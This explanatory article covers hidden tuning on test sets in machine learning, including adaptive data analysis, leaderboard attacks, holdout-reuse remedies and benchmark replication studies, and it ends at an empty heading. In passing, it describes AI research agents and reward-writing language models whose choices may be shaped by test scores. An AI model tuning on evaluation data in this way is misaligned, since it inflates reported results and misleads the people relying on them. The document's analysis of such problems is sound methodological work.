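# Hidden tuning to the test environment in machine learning and AI safety evaluation

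## How tuning can carry the answer into a result

In machine learning, hidden tuning means choosing a method's settings, scoring weights or test procedure using results from the environment later used to evaluate it, without counting that choice as part of the method. The reported score then seems to come from the method alone, although some of it came from a researcher who had already seen which choices worked there. The problem arises with image classifiers, game-playing programs and tests of whether an AI system behaves safely. Researchers disagree, sometimes sharply, about how much damage it does.

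### Data, settings and environments

A machine learning system gets its behaviour from examples. To build a spam filter, an engineer collects emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, then runs a training program that adjusts the filter's internal numbers (its parameters) until its answers match the marks. A good match on those emails is little evidence that the filter will work on new ones. As the University of Cambridge's teaching page *Dataset splitting* points out, a lookup table would be enough for a system that only had to handle examples from its training data. Engineers therefore adjust the parameters on one part of the data, the training set, and measure the finished filter on a test set of emails that they didn't use to build it.

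Training also depends on settings called hyperparameters, such as how large a step to take at each adjustment (the learning rate), how long to run, and how strongly to penalise extreme parameter values. A person or a search program chooses them before training starts, and training does not change them. The usual method is to try several values and keep the one that scores best. A third portion of the data, the validation set, is reserved for this comparison so that the test set can be used only once, to measure the chosen version.

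Practice has been looser than this from the start. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes what may be the first train-test split, from around 1960. Woody Bledsoe of Sandia Labs had characters handwritten by fifty people, and used forty writers for training and ten for testing. He got the error rate down to about 60% by tuning the hyperparameters. Since the two groups included all fifty writers, the settings came from scores on the ten test writers unless Bledsoe held back some of the forty.

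In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting in a simulator or game instead of from a fixed set of examples. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and training makes the actions that bring more reward more likely. The simulator or game is the agent's environment, and the word also means any other task or dataset on which people train or judge a method. The rule about validation data applies to whole environments too. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of an image collection in four styles. To judge a method on the paintings, one should choose its hyperparameters on the cartoons, sketches and photographs.

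*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small environments for safety questions, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells. In most of them, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. Each environment also has a performance function, a second score that measures what the designers wanted and that the agent never observes. In one grid, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box where the agent cannot retrieve it. Moving the box this way does not affect the reward, but the performance function deducts five or ten points for it. The performance function has the same role as test labels, and Leike and colleagues wrote that agents trained by "peeking" at it "would not constitute progress".

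### What separates hidden tuning from its neighbours

Tuning is ordinary work, and most methods fail without it. It becomes a problem when researchers use scores from the target environment to choose settings and leave this out of their account of the method. Leike and colleagues used different settings in different environments to control how randomly one of their two test agents behaved, and they discarded the worst quarter of all runs. They reported both choices, so readers can allow for them. If they had cut the two sentences that disclose this, every curve in the paper would look the same, and readers could not know to discount them.

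In ordinary overfitting, a model's parameters fit the noise in the training data. The blog post *A subtle way to over-fit* (2015) gives the standard example, in which a polynomial of degree 99 passes through all 100 noisy points drawn from a simple cubic curve but shows nothing about the curve itself. A test set exposes this because new points fall far from the polynomial. It cannot expose hidden tuning, because the researcher did the fitting by hand on that same test set. A 1973 textbook by Duda and Hart, which Hardt and Recht quote, called this "training on the testing data".

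Hidden tuning differs from contamination, in which test questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. For example, a language model might train on web pages that include the answer key to an exam. This can happen without anyone making a choice. Hidden tuning can affect a result even when the training data is clean, because it uses knowledge of which settings scored well on the test. Searching the training data for copied questions will catch contamination but not hidden tuning.

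The boundary between tuning and contamination is harder to draw when AI agents do the research. *ASIA* (2026) describes an agent that builds mathematical models of physical systems from measurements. Its rules barred it from using the test set to choose between models, but its logs still included the test scores, and the developers concede that these scores may have influenced its reasoning. They also note that the research literature supplied to such an agent reports results on test data. If an agent drops a model because of a poor test score in the log, it is tuning on the test set. Starting from the design that did best in published comparisons is closer to contamination, because the agent is using the results of other people's tuning that it read about.

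*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that textbooks forbid tuning on the test set and that an extreme view treats it as academic fraud. It also lists well-known software that does it. The official example code for PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, checks the model on its evaluation data after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version. One reason for the practice is that the organisers of popular benchmarks often withhold the official test labels, so researchers tune and report on the labelled data they have. "Fraud" seems the wrong word for code that anyone can download and read. The blog post *paper thoughts* (2024) classes further tuning after seeing the test score as a questionable research practice, which fits better. Unlike fabricating a score, hidden tuning doesn't require a lie. A researcher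 only has to fail to keep count of what they tried, and the score rises by the same amount whether or not they are honest.

### Three ways in

The most familiar route is through numerical settings. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example, in which every parameter of a learning algorithm's policy, the rule by which the agent picks actions, is declared a hyperparameter. Tuning then finds the best policy and leaves the algorithm nothing to learn, yet the usual procedure of tuning first and reporting fresh runs afterwards would rate the algorithm as optimal. Nobody publishes such a thing, but tuning ordinary hyperparameters has a weaker version of the same effect. How much an agent should explore before settling on a plan depends on the environment. For example, a maze with a distant prize requires more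 exploration than a maze with a near one. A researcher who finds the right amount by trial in a particular maze has therefore given the agent information about that maze.

The weights in a reward or score can carry more of the answer into a result. Designers often build a reward as a sum of terms, such as one for moving a robot's hand towards a button, one for touching it and one for pressing it, and the weights set how much each term counts. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 specialists for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 experts design a reward for a toy problem in which an agent on a small grid had to keep itself fed. Food and water lay in different corners, and the agent could eat only when it was not thirsty. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination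 of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Even so, 68% of the experts ended up with a reward that suited their own choice of algorithm or settings and did worse with others, and 53% wrote one whose best policy did not do the task they had in mind.

AI systems now run this loop too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares programs in which a language model writes a reward, trains an agent on it, reads the results and revises the reward. In one run, where the task was to press a button with a simulated robot arm, the language model wrote eight rewards. After equal amounts of training, the resulting agents succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time, and the program kept the best reward and reworked it. Later rounds mostly adjusted the coefficients of a weighted sum. Some of these programs rank their candidate rewards by the benchmark score, while others have no access to it.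 When a program ranks rewards by that score, part of the answer comes from the benchmark, even though no human did the tuning.

The evaluation protocol is the least visible route, because the method itself does not change. Researchers choose when to stop training and which metric, random seeds and environments to report. With a language model, they also choose the wording of the prompt and the harness, meaning the tools, memory and control code that let the model act on a task. Fleuret's lecture notes, *Proper evaluation protocols*, show how much the seed alone can matter. Fleuret trained the same classifier of handwritten digits 100 times, changing only the random numbers from which training starts. The worst run had an error rate of 1.3%, the median run 1.0% and the best 0.82%. Researchers who published only the best run could report an error rate nearly a fifth lower than the median without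 changing the method. Fleuret's list of ways to cheat also includes dropping the datasets on which a method fails and ending the investigation as soon as a good number appears.

### A hundred coin-flippers

Choosing the classifier with the best test score can produce an above-chance result even when no classifier is better than chance. Suppose 100 classifiers take a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, each answering every question by flipping a fair coin. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, and its score has a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5 points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will average about 50 + 2.5 × 5, or 62 to 63%. The chance that at least one classifier scores 60% or higher is about 94%.

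A researcher who presents only the winner can truthfully say that it was never trained on any test question. But its expected score on 100 new questions is 50.

The length of the test affects the best score more than the number of attempts does. On a 100-question test, the best of ten coin-flippers averages about 58%, and the best of a thousand about 66%. With 10,000 questions, the standard deviation falls to half a point and the best of a hundred averages only 51.3%. Hardt and Recht give the general rule that, for k predictors and n test questions, the largest error among the k estimated scores is of the order of √(log k / n), provided that the researcher fixed all k predictors before seeing any scores. Adaptive reuse, in which earlier scores on a test shape later attempts, violates that condition.

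Coin-flippers are an extreme case because no candidate is better than another, so the winner's lead is entirely luck. Real candidates differ in quality, and the one with the best score is often good. Fregonara and colleagues tried thirty random settings per run for forty pairings of model and benchmark. Choosing on the test set instead of a validation set raised the average score by between 0.1 and 2.8 percentage points. This is much less than the coin-flippers' twelve points, but some papers report gains of only one or two.

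### The vase

The next example is invented and involves no luck. A robot has to fetch a parcel from the far side of a room. The short route earns a reward of 8 but breaks a vase. A longer detour earns 5, and idling earns 0. The designer wants a robot that avoids needless damage in general, so they add a side-effect penalty, which is a measure of how much the robot has changed the room multiplied by a weight w. The short route changes the room by 1.5 units. The detour changes it by 0.5 because the robot has to nudge a chair aside.

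The robot picks the largest of three totals: 8 − 1.5w for the short route, 5 − 0.5w for the detour, and 0 for idling. The detour beats the short route when w is above 3 and beats idling when w is below 10, so the robot goes round the vase only when w is between 3 and 10. The designer tries a few weights, watches what happens, settles on 5, and reports that the penalty prevents side effects.

In a second room, identical except that every reward is ten times as large, the same algebra gives a window of 30 to 100.

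| Weight w | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | breaks the vase | breaks the vase |
| 5 | takes the detour | breaks the vase |
| 20 | idles | breaks the vase |
| 50 | idles | takes the detour |

No weight works in both rooms. The designer could treat this as a difference in units and divide all rewards by the largest one available, much as Leike and colleagues rescaled rewards for one of their agents. This works for these two rooms, but it fails in a room where the short route is still worth 8 and the detour only 1, because there w would have to be both above 7 and below 2.

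The more serious difficulty is how the designer chose the weight of 5. The formula counts the loss of the vase as 1.5 units of change, regardless of what the vase is worth. If the vase were replaced by a cobweb that the owner would be glad to lose, and the cobweb also counted for 1.5, every total would stay the same, but the right weight would be anything below 3. Only the designer's knowledge that the vase matters and the cobweb doesn't separates the two cases, and the designer used that knowledge to find the range between 3 and 10. Published work on such penalties has also set the weight by looking at results. For example, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) searched for the best-scoring value separately in each environment. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes the general pattern, in which designers make sure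 that a reward produces the right behaviour in the situations they have thought of, but the agent eventually meets a situation they haven't considered.

People who accept this arithmetic draw four different conclusions from it. Some hold that repeated tuning on a test invalidates the test. Others answer that benchmarks have held up under heavy reuse in practice. A third group accepts tuning as long as researchers count it as part of the method. A fourth considers it legitimate to fit a system to its environment, since a system that works where its owners need it has done its job. The disagreement is about whether the selection used information that the method should not have, whether the tuned result holds in a new environment, and whether unreported choices could have produced the finding.

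## The case that repeated tuning invalidates a test

The strictest view comes from adaptive data analysis, a field between statistics and computer science that took shape around 2014. A test score is a good guide to a model's accuracy on new examples because nobody used the test items to build the model. Once researchers use earlier test scores to choose their next model, that model is no longer independent of the test items, even if nobody looked at them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, note that people rarely use a holdout set (another name for a test set) only once, and they give hyperparameter tuning as a prominent example of adaptive reuse. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, describes this loss of independence as "what invalidates classical confidence bounds".

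When researchers repeatedly tune a system against the same test, the standard argument that the test score must be close to correct fails, although the score may still be correct. How badly the argument fails depends on how much researchers learn from each score and what they do with it.

### Models chosen in advance

Suppose a researcher settles on k models before anyone draws the n test items. Each model's score is then an average of n independent results, one per item, each either right or wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of this kind, puts a ceiling on the chance of a large miss. The probability that one model's score lies more than ε away from its true accuracy is at most 2 · exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the k scores misses by that much cannot exceed the sum of the k separate chances, a step known as the union bound. Adding them up gives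 the guarantee from which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start:

P(any score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives √(ln(40k) / 2n), the source of Hardt and Recht's rule of √(log k / n). On a test of 10,000 items, ε is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.2 for 400 models and 3.0 for a million. A researcher who fixes the list of models in advance can therefore try a very large number of them on the same items.

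### Why the proof fails under feedback

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model chosen without reference to the test items. Blum and Hardt write an adaptive researcher's choice of model at step t as fₜ = A(f₁, R₁, …, fₜ₋₁, Rₜ₋₁), where A is some function of the earlier models f and their scores R. Those scores came from the test items, so the new model depends on the items too. The researcher may have arrived at the model because it suits those items, in which case its results on them are no longer a fair sample of its results in general.

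The proof still works if it covers every model that the researcher might have ended up with. Suppose the researcher learns only whether each of 400 submissions scored above or below half, and then builds a final model. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of answers, and so up to 2⁴⁰⁰ possible final models. Replacing k with that number in the formula turns log k into 400 × log 2. In general, k answers of this kind give an error of the order of √(k/n) instead of √(log k / n). On 10,000 items, the guarantee for the final model loosens from 2.2 points to about 12. Exact scores reveal more than a yes or no, so they allow even more possible models.

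A margin of 12 points is too wide to compare models that differ by one or two. It might also be far wider than necessary, since it allows for every possible way of using the answers, including very strange ones. But Blum and Hardt showed that the order of magnitude is right by describing a simple procedure that produces such an error.

### The boosting attack

Their setting was Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. Contestants receive the test items without the labels, submit a list of guessed labels and see their score on a public leaderboard. The boosting attack requires no model and no look at the items. When each label is either 0 or 1, it goes like this:

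1. Submit k lists of labels, choosing every label by a coin flip.
2. Write down the score of each list.
3. In every list that scored below half, flip all the labels, so that the list now scores above half.
4. For each item, take the label that most of the lists give it, and submit the result.

In Blum and Hardt's version, the attacker discards the low-scoring lists at step 3. Hardt's later code flips them instead, which works better because a list that is wrong slightly more often than chance is as informative as one that is right slightly more often than chance.

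Suppose a test has 10,000 items whose true labels are coin flips, so no method can really do better than 50%, and 400 lists of random guesses are scored on it. The scores have a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Flipping every list that scores below 50% raises the average score to about 50.4%, so each list has a probability of about 0.504 of being right on a given item. Among the 400 votes on that item, right labels outnumber wrong ones by an average of 400 × 0.008, or 3.2, with a standard deviation of √400, or 20. The right label therefore wins about 56% of the time, so the majority vote scores about 56% on the test but 50% on any items that did not count towards the lists' scores.

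| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 400 | 51.5% | 56.3% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 51.7% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

The best single list scores highest by luck, like the winner of a coin-flipping contest. The vote does much better because it pools the small amount of luck in every list. When the number of submissions, k, is well below the number of test examples, n, the vote's accuracy exceeds 50% by about √(k/n)/π, so four times as many submissions double the lead.

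An accurate count of attempts would not expose the problem, because the usual correction for 401 submissions allows an error of 2.2 points and the vote is off by 6.3. Kaggle's defences at the time did not rule out the attack either. Kaggle limited how often contestants could submit and rounded scores to five decimal places, but Blum and Hardt's theorem covers any rounding finer than about 1/√n, which is one percentage point on 10,000 items. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. The public score kept improving with more submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance.

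Only the last submission in the attack depends on earlier scores. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) sorts analyses by their number of rounds, where a round is a batch of questions all chosen before any of them is answered. The boosting attack has two rounds, first the 400 lists and then the vote. An organiser who knew this could score the lists on one half of the test items and the vote on the other half, and the vote would score near 50%. But tuning can have as many rounds as training runs, and giving each run its own portion of the test data soon uses it up.

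### An honest analyst and a reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues constructed a case in which the analyst, unlike the attacker above, wants a true score. They took the idea from a 1983 simulation by the statistician David Freedman, which Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) also describes. Freedman selected the variables that seemed related to an outcome, fitted a model to them on the same data, and got statistically significant results although no relationship existed.

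In the 2015 experiment, the analyst had 20,000 examples, half for training and half held out. Each example consisted of 10,000 random numbers, called attributes, and a random label. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training half and, as a precaution, kept only those that also correlated with it in the same direction in the held-out half. A classifier then predicted the label by a vote of the 500 remaining attributes with the strongest training correlations. It scored over 63% on the held-out half, although its true accuracy was 50%. This works like the boosting attack, with attributes in place of random lists. The analyst kept each of the 500 attributes partly because it correlated by chance with the held-out labels, and the vote combined these chance correlations.

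Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which keeps the held-out data away from the analyst and answers questions about it. A question might be how accurate a classifier is, or how strongly an attribute correlates with the label. For each one, Thresholdout does the following:

1. It computes the answer on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds some random noise, it returns the training answer.
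3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer with fresh noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

An analyst whose ideas hold up on the held-out data thus learns almost nothing else about it. With a threshold of 0.04, Thresholdout stopped the false discovery in the experiment and reported an accuracy within about four points of the truth. Dwork and colleagues also tried data in which 20 of the 10,000 attributes were weakly related to the label, enough for a true accuracy of at most about 61%. The analyst still found a good classifier, so the noise had not hidden the real signal.

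The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a database without exposing anyone in it. An algorithm is differentially private if replacing any single record barely changes the probability of any output. This helps with testing because a model can overfit a test set only by exploiting peculiarities of the items in it. If the answers would have been almost as likely with any one item swapped for another, they reveal little about those peculiarities, and nothing the analyst does with them afterwards can reveal more. Each answer still leaks a little information, and a budget is needed because the leaks add up.

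The guarantee allows the number of questions to grow exponentially with the number of held-out items, provided that the number of detected disagreements grows more slowly than the square of the number of items. But it can require a very large held-out set. If an analyst asks 500 questions, wants every answer to be within five points with 95% confidence, and has a budget of one disagreement, Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about 6.5 million held-out items. About 2,000 are enough if the analyst fixes the 500 questions in advance. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use. Their experiment shows that the method can work at a realistic size, but they used less noise than the proof requires, so the guarantee does not apply to that experiment.

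Thresholdout also assumes that someone controls access to the held-out data, so it does not work for benchmarks that researchers can download with their labels. The proof that allows for many disagreements assumes that the test items are independent draws from one source. Almost all of this theory makes the same assumption, according to *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025), and much less is known about data whose items are related. This gap matters for tests of agents, where a thousand episodes may all come from the same few mazes.

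### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, an algorithm called the Ladder, aims to estimate only the best score so far, because a leaderboard doesn't need an accurate score for every submission. When a new submission beats the best score by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score, so the contestant learns only that there was no clear improvement.

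The earlier counting argument explains why this works. Four hundred yes-or-no answers can form 2⁴⁰⁰ sequences, but if at most ten of the answers are "yes", only about 3 × 10¹⁹ sequences remain. On 10,000 items, this reduction alone tightens the guarantee for a final model from 12 points to about 5. The Ladder enforces such a limit automatically, because scores run from 0 to 1 and a margin of 0.05 lets the record improve about twenty times at most, however many submissions arrive. The argument must also account for the published scores, which weakens the result somewhat. Blum and Hardt proved that the error of the published record is of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

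The number of submissions now appears only inside a logarithm, as it does for models chosen in advance, but the cube root makes the guarantee loose. For 400 submissions on 10,000 items, the Ladder's theorem guarantees the published record only to within about 16 points at 95% confidence. For a million submissions, the figure is about 19 points. The guarantee is therefore poor even for light use, but heavy use makes it only slightly worse.

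The Ladder performed far better in trials than these figures suggest. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own margin, publishing a score when the improvement exceeds one standard error. They also adapted the boosting attack to work better against it. Even so, the published score was off by no more than one would expect from the luckiest of k random lists. They then replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The Ladder's rankings nearly matched Kaggle's, with sixth and eighth place swapped in the final top ten. Since that contest had shown little overfitting, the replay is evidence that the Ladder does not harm an honest contest, but it is not much evidence of how much the Ladder helps.

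The Ladder's main drawback for a researcher tuning a method is that it gives no feedback on poor submissions, so the researcher can't tell which of two poor learning rates is better. It also assumes that each contestant has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds.

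Hardt later found a way round the Ladder too. An attacker who already knows the labels of some easy items can first get them wrong on purpose, then correct a few with each submission. Each random list then includes a real improvement, so the Ladder keeps publishing scores. Hardt's answer, the Shaky Ladder, adds noise to both the comparison and the published score. Its error bound is also better, shrinking roughly as 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3). In Hardt's simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n neutralised most of the attack. On 10,000 items this is three percentage points, about as large as many published improvements.

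### The limits of any scheme

The error of √(k/n) is specific to publishing raw scores, though it is sometimes quoted as the error of adaptive testing in general. Hardt proved that when k is at most n, no scheme whose answers stay within about 1/(2√n) of the raw scores can do better. Schemes that add more noise can do better. For about a decade the best general ones had an error of the order of k^(1/4)/√n, and nobody knew whether a smaller error was possible.

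*Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) settled the matter with a computer-checked proof. Its scheme splits the test data into a chain of blocks and predicts the answer to each question from a weighted average of the items in each block, with equal weights in the last block. When neighbouring blocks disagree, the scheme adjusts the weights and keeps the adjustment for later questions, so corrections use little of its privacy budget. For k questions on n items, the error is about √k/n + 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, which nearly matches the known lower limit. For 400 questions on 10,000 items, ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is 0.2 with raw scores, 0.045 with the older schemes and 0.012 with the new one, compared with 0.01 for a single question. In principle, adaptive reuse adds almost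 no error until the number of questions approaches the number of items. In practice, the logarithmic factors may be large, and leaderboards publish raw scores.

Adaptivity still requires more data when k is large. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) describes a provable exponential gap: the data required grows with log k when the analyst fixes the questions in advance, and with √k when each question can depend on the last answer.

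Given a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient scheme can stay accurate for many more than about n² adaptive questions on a test set of n items. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved a limit of about n³, and *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered it to about n². *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) explains the method. The attacker asks about n² carefully designed questions, whose answers together reveal most of the items in the test set. The last question has the answer 0 for every item in the set and a different answer for items outside it. A scheme with access only to its own items cannot answer this correctly, and encryption prevents it from reading the others.

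Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that an analyst with unlimited computing power can defeat any scheme without random noise after roughly n questions. Against analysts with realistic computing power, noise that only looks random is enough.

For a test of 10,000 items, n² is 100 million, and the attacker in these proofs knows the true distribution of the data, which a real researcher is trying to find out. So the n² limit matters less for ordinary tuning than the boosting attack, which works after a few hundred submissions and requires no knowledge of the data.

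### Researchers who are not attackers

Researchers tuning a model try changes that they have some reason to expect will help, rather than submitting random guesses, and they mostly use the score to decide whether to keep a change. In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Zrnic and Hardt (2019) acknowledge that the field is often criticized as pessimistic, and they attribute this to a model in which the analyst can use all available information to bias the result. They study analysts whose knowledge changes by fixed rules as answers come in. Restricting those rules gives error bounds that range smoothly from √(log k / n), the bound for models chosen in advance, to the worst case. Their framework covers gradient descent, the standard way of training a model by small repeated adjustments, and helps explain why it overfits less than such an adaptive procedure might.

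Blum and Hardt argue that researchers who only check whether their latest model is well above their previous best, and ignore smaller differences, are informally following the Ladder algorithm and get much of its protection. This seems a fair description of a careful researcher who tries one idea a week, but it fits less well when someone compares fifty settings and picks whichever is ahead by a tenth of a point.

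Tuning can inflate a test score even when nobody intends to cheat, however. The analyst in Dwork and colleagues' experiment reported 63% accuracy for a classifier that did no better than a coin flip. A search program that adjusts hundreds of settings to raise a test score may well exploit small differences more thoroughly than a person would. Deliberate attacks also work in practice. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard*, Whitehill (2017) used only the scores that Kaggle returned to work out the labels in a cervical cancer screening contest. This produced a perfect score and fourth place out of 848 in the first stage, which Kaggle ran mostly to let contestants see how they were doing.

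The objection is nonetheless right that √(k/n) describes a possible error rather than a measured one. A reader who knows only that a test had 10,000 items and that researchers consulted its raw scores 400 times can't rule out an error of six points, because a procedure exists that produces one. That is no evidence that the error is six points, or even one point. The actual error has to be measured. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings across more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of serious overfitting.

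## The case that benchmarks survive heavy reuse

Moritz Hardt, who helped build the theory of adaptive testing, was one of the researchers whose 2019 Kaggle meta-analysis found little overfitting from test-set reuse. Five years earlier, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which he wrote with Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues, had pointed to Kaggle's competitions as "clear evidence" that such reuse leads to overfitting. Hardt has since argued that the benchmarks of that period remained useful. Scores on a heavily reused test become less accurate, but the models' ranking mostly stays correct, so researchers can still use the test to decide which methods to build on.

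### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Some of the best evidence comes from two collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten classes. ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes, and competition over it drove much of the progress in image recognition in the 2010s. Researchers compared models on the same test images for almost a decade, and many tuned their hyperparameters directly on those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test pictures for CIFAR-10 and found that a broad range of models lost between 4 and 10 percentage points of accuracy on them (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018). They extended the experiment to ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

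They copied the original procedures as closely as they could. The new pictures came from the same sources, and for ImageNet they used only photographs uploaded to the website Flickr at around the same time as the originals. Two graduate students stood in for the paid students who had labelled CIFAR-10. The new tests had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, enough to measure a model's accuracy to within about one point. The researchers then ran models from a decade of published work on both the old and the new images. A selection of the results:

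| Test | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop | Rank, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 to 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23 to 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 to 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 to 3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 to 64 |
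| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65 to 65 |

Every model did worse on the new images, and on ImageNet the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. Chance cannot explain drops this large, so the cause must be overfitting to the old images or some difference between the old and new images.

Recht and colleagues separated these two causes by comparing many models, since nobody can tell them apart from a single model's results. The newest models came after the longest period of tuning on the old test, so they should have dropped the most if tuning had caused the drops, but they dropped the least. Each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and the figure for ImageNet was about 1.1.

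Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they tested how much small differences in labelling could matter. ImageNet's makers had paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, to look at grids of photographs and click those that showed a given object. Recht and colleagues did the same and recorded how many workers clicked each photograph. They then built three tests, all correctly labelled, from one pool of photographs. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 2 points higher on the photographs that workers clicked most often, 3 points lower on photographs that at least 70% of workers had clicked, and 12 points lower on photographs chosen to match the original test's click rates. The ImageNet results in the table come from this last test.

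This shows that a labelling detail can move scores by 14 points, about the same as the range of scores among the study's neural networks that came after AlexNet. That detail doesn't fully explain the drop, because workers clicked the matched photographs about as often as the originals (73% against 71%).

The steep slope on CIFAR-10 is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a model that scores 98% has few points to lose. In a simple model from Recht and colleagues, each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If a new test is harder by the same amount for every classifier, each should drop by the same amount on the scale Φ⁻¹(accuracy). On that scale, the best and worst CIFAR-10 models in the table both lose about 0.45. The important point is that the most heavily tuned models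 lost no more than the others, though they were not clearly more robust either.

The experiment has two limits as evidence about hidden tuning. First, tuning on the old images could have lowered every model's score on the new images by the same few points without changing the models' order, and Recht and colleagues say they cannot exclude this. Second, the order held mainly between models whose scores were well apart. The models in first and fourth place on the old ImageNet test, 0.4 points apart, both scored 72.2% on the new one. The experiment is good evidence that ten years of progress was real, but it offers little support for a half-point lead gained by tuning.

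### A hundred and twenty competitions

Kaggle provides a cleaner comparison because it splits each test set at random into two parts. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, while the private part decides the final ranking. In most contests the two parts differ in difficulty only by chance, so a public score well above the private one suggests overfitting from reuse. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Recht, Hardt and four colleagues compared the two scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each.

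They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy. In all but one, public and private scores rose together almost one for one. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the gaps between the two scores were larger but still typically under one percentage point. One of the busiest contests, on speech recognition, had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test examples. With more submissions (k) than examples (n), the worst-case error of √(k/n) exceeds 100%, so the bound gives no guarantee. Yet the leading submissions scored about a point higher on the private examples than on the public ones. The submissions came from many teams, so no single contestant got nearly that much feedback, but the result is still far from the worst case.

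A finer statistical test did find traces of overfitting. In the largest contests, gaps between public and private scores were often bigger than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. Roelofs and colleagues point out that with hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a trivial gap is statistically significant.

In five contests, public scores were on average more than two points too high. One contest had not split its data randomly, and the others had very small tests. The smallest had 90 public examples. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test that many people will reuse, and most tests of AI agents have far fewer.

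Kaggle contestants also know that a hidden test will decide the prize, so chasing tiny gains on the public leaderboard can cost them money. Researchers often lack this reason for caution, because they tune on a published benchmark and report their score on it without facing a second test.

Roelofs and colleagues deliberately left changes of rank out of their analysis, because contestants with nearly equal scores swap places by luck even when nobody has overfitted. Advocates of competitions sometimes take more from the study than it contains. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) expresses deep surprise that reuse had done so little harm, and says that public Kaggle scores were a remarkably good guide to the private ranking. The study's evidence is only about scores, where its results are more favourable than those of the ImageNet experiment.

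The evidence from automated tuning is more mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines automated hyperparameter searches on validation data. Overtuning happens when continuing a search leads to a setting that does worse on new data than one already found. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning. Averaging scores over several splits of the data reduced overtuning considerably compared with using a single held-out set.

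### Why reuse may do so little harm

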